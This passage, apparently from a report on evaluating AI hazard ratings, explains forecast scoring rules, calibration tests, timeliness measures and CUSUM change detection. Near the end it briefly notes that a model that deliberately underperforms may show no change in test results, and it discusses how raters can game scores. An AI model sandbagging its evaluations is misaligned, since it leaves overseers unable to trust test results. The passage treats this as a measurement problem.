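The score rewards honest forecasts. If a rater believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The plain distance between forecast and outcome does not reward honesty in this way, because a rater who believes the chance is 30% would get the lowest expected penalty by stating 0%.

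In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, a researcher groups the cases by stated probability. In group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of cases, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *o*ₖ the observed frequency. Let *n* be the total number of cases and *o* the overall frequency. Then:

- miscalibration is the sum of *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² over the groups, divided by *n*;
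- resolution is the sum of *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² over the groups, divided by *n*;
- uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*).

Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the average, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so the rater can't affect it. The table compares the rater's probabilities with the same probabilities divided by ten, and with a forecast of 40% for every model.

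| Probabilities for Critical, High and below High | Accuracy ratio | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30%, 10% | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.093 | 0.240 | 0.154 |
| 9%, 3%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.240 | 0.358 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Dividing every probability by ten preserves the ranking and the resolution but ruins the calibration. The resulting forecasts score worse than giving every model the same probability, equal to the overall event rate. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which model needs more protection, so a rater shouldn't aim for calibration alone.

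The miscalibration term, 0.007, is this low partly by luck. Even if the rater's probabilities were exactly right, the term would average 0.039 for ten models in groups of two, three and five, because the observed frequency in such small groups rarely matches the stated percentage.

### Rare events and the logarithmic score

Brier scores are hard to interpret when events are rare. Suppose each model has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a specified harm. A forecaster who states 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for one who states 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low.

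The Basel Committee recommends comparing the score with that of a trivial forecast, which gives every case the overall frequency. For the ten models, the rater's score of 0.154 is 36% better than the trivial forecast's 0.240. Measuring scores this way makes them easier to compare across samples, but the two forecasters of the rare harm would still be only 1% apart.

The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters better. It is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and lower is again better. The forecaster who states 1% has an expected score of 0.056, and the one who states 0.01% has 0.092, about 65% worse.

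The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single surprise can dominate it. Under the rater's original probabilities, the ten models' scores total 4.85, and 2.30 of that comes from the one confirmed model rated below High. If the rater had given that model a 0% chance, the total would be infinite. For severe hazards, this harshness is mostly a good thing, because calling a disaster impossible is a much worse mistake than calling it unlikely. A rater can avoid infinite scores by never stating exactly 0% or 100%.

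### Forecasting the next rating

A forecast of a model's or developer's next rating covers several ordered levels. The ranked probability score accounts for the order by comparing running totals of the forecast probabilities with those of the actual outcome. Suppose a developer is at level 2 of four, a forecaster gives the probabilities below for its level in a year, and the developer ends up at level 3.

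| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Running total of the forecast | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Running total of the outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0 |

The score is the sum of the last row, 0.38, and lower is better. Predicting with certainty that the developer would stay at level 2 scores 1, and predicting level 1 with certainty scores 2 because it is further from the actual outcome.

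If the developer had stayed at level 2, however, the prediction of no change would have scored 0 and the spread-out forecast 0.18. If levels 2 and 3 are the only realistic outcomes, the spread-out forecast scores better on average only when the chance of moving to level 3 is above 22.5%. Since most credit ratings don't change in a given year, a forecast of "no change" is surprisingly hard to beat.

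A row of a transition matrix is a fairer benchmark. In the invented AI matrix, a developer at High has a 9.5% chance of reaching Critical within a year. If that figure is right, a forecast based on it will score 0.086 on average, compared with 0.095 for "no change". A forecaster who can't score below 0.086 has added nothing to the historical rates.

### Scoring a rater against its own ratings

A forecast of a rating predicts what the rater will publish, which may differ from how dangerous the model is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk levels during 2025. The table adds the Brier score of the median forecast.

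| Category | Change | Median probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void, as OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The average score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but the survey illustrates a problem with the outcome they were forecasting. According to Epoch AI, some respondents lowered their probabilities because they thought OpenAI had reasons to underreport rising risks, so their forecasts reflected their views of the company as well as of AI.

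These were still reasonable questions for outsiders to forecast, but if OpenAI had made the forecasts, it would have controlled the answers. A rater that gives a 5% chance that its rating will worsen and then leaves the rating unchanged gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, regardless of what its model can do. It can also void a question by abolishing the category. Later ratings by the same rater are useful for studying momentum and reversals, but a calibration test needs an outcome that the rater doesn't decide, such as whether outside testers confirm a capability.

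Using a panel's later opinion as the outcome reduces this problem, but a forecast of the panel's opinion can be mistaken for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* challenged its statement that respondents gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress. The respondents had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match to reality. Someone who is sure that 28% of the panel will choose slow progress and 50% will choose moderate progress thinks the slow scenario has almost no chance of being the panel's top choice. The institute later corrected its wording.

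### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a High rating means a 10% yearly chance of the outcome event. If that is right, 20 independent models rated High still have a 12% chance of going a year without an event, so a year with no events would not be enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. The chance is 5.2% with 28 models and 4.7% with 29, so researchers need at least 29 models without an event to reject it.

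Even 29 cases may not be enough to catch a rater who exaggerates the risk. If the true risk is 2%, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 29 models will have the event, and the test requires that none do.

Detecting the opposite error, a stated risk that is too low, requires at least five events among 20 models. If the true risk is 20%, twice the stated 10%, five or more events will occur only 37% of the time, so a test of this size would usually miss the error.

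A single batch of forecasts can prove little about calibration. For example, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give about an 80% chance that AI will be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year. If the five are independent and 80% is right, all five will come true 33% of the time, and three or fewer will come true 26% of the time, so neither result would show that the 80% was wrong.

Running many tests creates false alarms. If a rater covers five developers in four domains, researchers who test each of the 20 combinations at the 5% level should expect one rejection even if every probability is correct. They can combine all 20 in one test or apply a stricter significance level to each, but both approaches need more data than AI raters have.

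### Related models and overlapping years

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but credit research shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The Basel Committee gives the example of 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of default. If defaults are independent, a test at the 1% significance level would reject the 1% estimate as too low after 19 or more defaults. If a shared influence such as the economy gives any two companies' defaults a correlation of just under 0.01, the threshold should be 49.

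Adding companies barely helps. If *n* cases each have a correlation of ρ with every other, their average is about as informative as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With the Basel Committee's correlation of 0.0094, 1,000 companies are worth about 96 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about 105. No number of companies in the same year can be worth more than 106, because a single recession affects them all.

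Hazard events are probably much more correlated across AI models than defaults are across companies. For instance, a new way to get around safeguards may work on all of a developer's models. If the correlation were 0.2, to take an illustrative figure, 20 models would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. Four independent models that each had a 10% risk would have no events 66% of the time, so seeing no events among the 20 models would be almost no evidence against a 10% risk.

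Overlapping periods have a similar effect. Metz lists 16 monthly forecasts, from January 2010 to April 2011, and 11 of them were within three defaults of the actual number. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than 11 separate successes would be, because each forecast covers 12 months and shares 11 of them with the next. Together the forecasts span only 27 months, or a little over two separate years. The errors also came in a run. Moody's expected about 32 defaults in the year from May 2010 and about 34 in the year from June, and there were 41 in each.

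One way to allow for dependence within a year is to treat each year's average result as a single observation. The Basel Committee finds that one such test, which it calls the normal test, rarely rejects correct probabilities but often misses wrong ones when it has only five years of data. AI hazard ratings have an even shorter history. Raters can still help others group related cases by publishing start and end dates for every forecast and saying which models derive from which.

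### How AI forecasters have done

The largest relevant test began in 2022, when 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers.

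| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters did worse. But the four results all reflect the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a rule of predicting no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

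Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. So a good record of predicting benchmark scores is not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of that risk, whether high or low.

Forecasts about biological risk show the same contrast between questions that resolve quickly and those that don't. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving lab problems.

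The respondents expected AI to take until 2030 to reach such capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists within months of the survey, so the capability forecast was soon known to be wrong. The forecast of harm is nearly impossible to check, because rejecting a constant yearly risk of 1.5% at the 5% level would take 199 years without such an epidemic.

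Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. The models were less useful than most respondents expected. The median respondent also expected 12% of the novices without AI to complete three core tasks, but only 7% did.

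Forecasters underestimated what models could do in tests and overestimated how much models helped novices with laboratory work. Raising every AI forecast would reduce the first error but increase the second, so a rater should keep separate calibration records for capability and practical effect.

AI systems could supply many more forecasts to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval.

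The quickest way to build a track record for such a system is to ask it about events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into these tests in many ways. For example, a model that read about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during training would seem to predict it well. A rater that uses AI to estimate hazards should count only the probabilities it published before the outcome was known.

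## Scoring ratings for timeliness

A rater who gives every model the same probability can be perfectly calibrated without ever warning anyone, so researchers have to measure timeliness separately. They can use the warning time before an outcome event, the average rating in the months before it, the lag behind another indicator, or an accuracy score averaged over time.

### Warning time and the average rating before an event

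Warning time runs from the first rating change that counts as a warning to the outcome event. Deciding which change counts is the hard part. For example, Aldermoor Ferries, the invented company, defaulted on 14 February 2025, and its rating history supports four answers.

| What counts as the warning | Date | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative outlook | 5 June 2023 | 620 days |
| Watch placement | 20 February 2024 | 360 days |
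| Downgrade to B- | 2 May 2024 | 288 days |
| Downgrade to CCC | 10 January 2025 | 35 days |

The date of the event matters too. If default is dated from the missed payment on 15 January rather than the end of the grace period, every figure falls by 30 days, and the CCC rating's notice to investors shrinks to five days. Researchers should fix both definitions before they look at the data, because otherwise they can choose ones that make almost any agency look prompt or slow.

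A longer warning time isn't always better. S&P Global Ratings first rated Lumen Technologies BB-, a speculative grade, in December 1980, but Lumen didn't default until March 2024, and nobody could have acted on a warning 43 years ahead. Range Parent defaulted 35 days after its first rating, but that rating was CCC-, so S&P had warned investors from the start.

The average rating before the event is calculated from the ratings over a whole period instead of the rating on one date. Cantor and Mann list it among the measures of a rating system's accuracy. The scale runs from 1 for AAA to 22 for D. In its last year, Aldermoor spent 78 days at B+ (14), 253 at B- (16) and 35 at CCC (18), for an average of 15.8, or roughly B-. If the agency had cut the rating straight to CCC in May 2024, the average would have been 17.1.

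Comparing these averages over time is risky. Among companies that defaulted in the last three years of S&P's study, the median rating was already CCC+ about a year before default. For all defaults since 1981, it was still B- nine months before. S&P may have become quicker to downgrade, but repeat defaulters also lower the typical rating before default, because S&P often rates them CCC+ or lower when it first rates them again after each default.

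### Lag behind another indicator

Lag is the time a rating takes to follow some other measure of risk, such as a market-implied rating.

*Market implied Rating Divergence* compares Moody's ratings of Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, with the ratings implied by market prices. Moody's rated Lehman A1 at the start of that year and A2 in early September. The ratings implied by Lehman's bond prices, its share price and the cost of insuring against its default were already around Baa2 to Ba1 in early 2008, four to six notches below A1.

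Unlike warning time, lag can be measured for companies that never default. But measuring it means treating the other indicator as correct, even one as volatile as a market-implied rating. People also remember Lehman because it failed. A fair test would cover every company whose market-implied rating fell as far as Lehman's, including those that recovered.

AI models have no market price for hazard. The nearest substitute is test results from outside testers such as AISI but, as in Astra's case, a rating that comes three months before them isn't necessarily early.

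### Why counting only disasters rewards constant alarm

A more serious weakness of warning time and the average rating before an event is that both leave out every case in which no event occurred. A rater can therefore get the best possible result on both by giving every model the highest rating from its first day.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how badly this can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The best possible forecast is the predictable part alone. A deliberately bad "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to that part.

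| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 (about the highest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse overall but does better on the extreme cases. When an outcome is extreme, the cause is usually large noise that nobody could have predicted, and the extremist's constant exaggeration happens to offset that noise.

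Forecasters can face serious consequences for failing to warn of a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects such scrutiny after a disaster, but none after a false alarm, has a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk.

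*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the stated probability, never by the outcome. For AI hazard ratings, this means examining all the models that a rater placed at Critical, whether or not they later caused trouble.

### Two raters over 12 months

An accuracy score averaged over time includes the cases where nothing happens and still rewards early warnings. Suppose that each month, two raters estimate the probability that outside testers will confirm a dangerous capability by the end of the year. Any confirmation comes at the end of month 12.

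- Rater A says 5% for 11 months, then 90% for one.
- Rater B says 5% for six months, 50% for three, then 90% for three.

If the event occurs, a monthly forecast of 5% has a Brier score (the squared error of a probability) of 0.95², or 0.9025. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 90% scores 0.01. Rater A's average is (11 × 0.9025 + 0.01)/12, or 0.828. Rater B's is (6 × 0.9025 + 3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.01)/12, or 0.516. A score based only on the final forecast would be 0.01 for both, so it would not distinguish them.

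If the event does not occur, Rater A stays at 5% all year and scores 0.0025. Rater B still rises to 50% for three months, then returns to 5%, and scores 0.064. The table also includes Rater C, who always gives 90%.

| Rater | Event occurs | No event | Average if 10% of cases have the event | Average if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.828 | 0.0025 | 0.085 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.516 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.155 |
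| C | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.730 | 0.650 |

Someone who looked only at the first column of scores would hire Rater C. Over all cases, C is by far the worst.

Whether A or B scores better depends on how common the event is. Relative to A, B gains 0.312 when the event occurs and loses 0.062 when it doesn't. If *q* is the share of cases with the event, B scores better when 0.312*q* is greater than 0.062(1 − *q*), so its early warnings are an advantage only when *q* is above about 17%.

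This score still mixes timeliness with calibration. If the first sign of the capability appeared in month 12, Rater A reacted at once and Rater B was lucky. The scores alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the first sign appeared earlier, so a record of when the evidence arrived is also needed.

### Questions that close early

Forecasting platforms have used time-averaged scores for years. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that each forecast is weighted by how long it stands. The platform's basic score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete confidence in the right answer. In the FAQ's example, a question is open for five days and the answer is yes. A forecaster who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80% on the next four, gets daily scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27.

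Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced time-averaging to reward people for being right early, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It acknowledged the drawback that a last-minute forecast then has very little effect. This is mostly good for hazard ratings, but a rater who gets decisive evidence on the last day should still have a reason to publish it.

The averaging goes wrong if a question closes early and the platform counts only the days until then. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the rule used by Good Judgment Open and similar sites. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of closing after two weeks because the event happens. Otherwise it stays open for a year and the answer is no.

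If the event happens, the first two weeks are the forecaster's whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says *p* for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected Brier score of

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 74%, although the true chance is 10%. The honest forecast scores 0.081 and the exaggerated one 0.026. Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme case, a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question. They print 99.86% as the best answer, but their own formula gives about 88%, which is still far above the true chance.

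They point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early probabilities looked too high. They don't think forecasters inflated them on purpose, and one question is weak evidence that the rule was responsible.

The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. Metaculus keeps the days after an early close in the average and gives them a score of 0. A forecaster who said 100% once the event had happened would also get a Brier score of 0. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the question closes early, and the best forecast is again 10%.

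This matters more for AI hazards than for most other subjects, because a harm or a confirmed capability can settle a question at any time, but its absence is certain only at the deadline. Suppose a rater gives a 5% chance that testers will confirm a capability within twelve months, and they confirm it after three. The rater's average squared error is 0.90 over those three months and 0.23 over the planned twelve. Only the twelve-month average gives the rater no reason to exaggerate, although it looks lenient.

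Raters can also improve their average score by choosing what to rate. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90% to protect that average. An AI rater who did this would skip borderline models, for which timely ratings are most useful, so someone else should choose which models are rated.

### Detecting a change with CUSUM

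A rater often has a stream of test results and must decide when they have changed enough to justify a warning. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, in which results follow one pattern until an unknown date and another afterwards. The aim is to detect the change with the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. Researchers usually express that rate as the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed.

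The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. It has four steps:

1. State how likely each result is before the change and after it.
2. For each new result, take the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The answer is positive if the result points to a change.
3. Add this to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
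4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

If *W*ₙ is the total after result *x*ₙ, and *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probabilities before and after the change, then

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)))

Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that new evidence would first have to cancel.

Suppose a rater has a model attack a simulated network once a week, using the latest public tools. The model succeeds in 20% of runs until somebody publishes a better tool just after week 6, and in 50% of runs from then on. Each success adds ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, to the total, and each failure adds ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47.

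| Week | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 0.92 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.45 |
| 4 | Failure | 0 |
| 5 | Failure | 0 |
| 6 | Failure | 0 |
| 7 | Success | 0.92 |
| 8 | Failure | 0.45 |
| 9 | Success | 1.36 |
| 10 | Success | 2.28 |
| 11 | Failure | 1.81 |
| 12 | Success | 2.73 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes in week 10, four weeks after the tool appeared. The next table compares three thresholds. Its averages are calculated from the success rates, assuming the total is zero when the change comes.

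| Threshold | Alarm in this example | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Week 2 (false) | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 | Week 10 | 58 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2.5 | Week 12 | 91 weeks | 9.5 weeks |

The lowest threshold is too sensitive to be useful, because any success raises the alarm. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 2 makes false alarms more than eleven times rarer but the delay only four times longer.

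For high thresholds, Xie and colleagues approximate the delay as the threshold divided by the average amount that each result adds after the change, which is 0.22 here. The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about ln(10)/0.22, or ten weeks, to the delay. If false alarms are rare, the results are independent and the rater knows both patterns, no method with the same false alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay.

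Small changes take far longer to detect. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates CUSUM with a biased coin whose chance of one result rises from 1/5 to 1/4, and compares thresholds of 6 and 22. By the same approximation, the delay would be about 800 tosses at the lower threshold and 3,000 at the higher one. An AI rater with a few dozen expensive test runs could not reliably detect a change that small.

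AI hazards also don't fully fit CUSUM's assumptions. Capability may rise gradually instead of jumping, and the rater has to guess the success rate after the change. If a model deliberately underperforms, its results may not change at all. CUSUM is still useful because the rater has to choose a threshold before seeing the results, and outsiders get a date on which the evidence met that threshold.

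### A timeliness scorecard

Any single measure is easy to game, so a scorecard should combine several. The scorecard below covers an invented rater that follows ten series over two years, each for one developer in one domain, and reviews each series every three months. Outside testers confirm the specified capability in five of the ten.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Months that a worse rating had been in force when the event occurred, or 0 if there was none | 9, 7, 6, 4 and 0 |
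| False alarms | Worsening changes with no event within 12 months | 3, lasting 15 months in total |
| Reversals | Changes that the rater undid within 12 months | 4 |
| Overdue reviews | Scheduled reviews not complete by their due date | 12 of 80 |
| Watch notices closed on time | Notices with a decision by the published deadline | 7 of 10 |

The events concern what an AI system can do with its safeguards off, so successful prevention doesn't make a worsened rating look like a false alarm. If a rating worsened less than 12 months before the end of the study and no event has followed yet, the change should count as pending.

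The weights should reflect how much harm late ratings and wrong ratings cause. Suppose developers need six months to prepare safeguards, and a month without necessary safeguards does *r* times as much harm as a month with needless ones.

The rater's two shortest warnings, four months and none, leave developers without safeguards for two and six months, eight in total. The two longest warnings come three months and one month earlier than necessary. Adding the 15 months of false alarms gives 19 months of needless safeguards, so the total cost is 8*r* + 19. The table compares this cost with the costs of ignoring the rater and of protecting every model all the time. It assumes that the five events occur 14 months into the study on average, and that none occurs in the first six months.

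| Policy | Months without necessary safeguards | Needless months | Cost if *r* = 1 | Cost if *r* = 10 | Cost if *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rater | 8 | 19 | 27 | 99 | 179 |
| Wait for the event | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 600 |
| Protect every model always | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Following the rater scores best when *r* is between about 0.9 and 18. Above that, constant protection scores better. This result is reasonable, because if a month without needed protection is 20 times as bad as a month of needless protection, developers should protect every model until better ratings are available.

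The same method shows the weights that the Brier score applies without anyone having chosen them. In the two-rater example, Rater A's one month of warning leaves developers five months short, while Rater B's false alarms cause three needless months. B is better when 5*rq* is greater than 3(1 − *q*). With an *r* of 10, B is better if the event occurs in more than 6% of cases, and with an *r* of 1, in more than 38%. The Brier score's threshold of 17% corresponds to an *r* of about 3.

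The penalty for a reversal should cover only the burden of switching, because the false-alarm penalty already covers the months of unneeded warning. Overdue reviews and late watch notices need no weight because the scorecard already counts the delays they cause in warnings, but they help explain why a warning was late.

### Late evidence and late action

A rating can be late because the evidence arrived late or because the rater was slow to act on it. As with late credit downgrades, researchers need dates to tell these apart, and a published criterion fixes the date when the evidence became sufficient. In the CUSUM example, the better tool appeared just after week 6 and the total reached 2 in week 10. If the rater raised the rating in week 13, four weeks of the delay came from late evidence and three from slow action. More frequent attack runs would shorten the first part, and a decision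 deadline would shorten the second.

The date on which the hazard changed is the hardest to find. A rater can estimate it by testing earlier versions of a model, if the developer kept them, with the tools available at the time. Outsiders can still measure late action without that date, but a rater who seldom runs tests will score well because they have little evidence to act on. If an overdue review finds evidence that was already available when the review was due, it should therefore count as late action from the due date.
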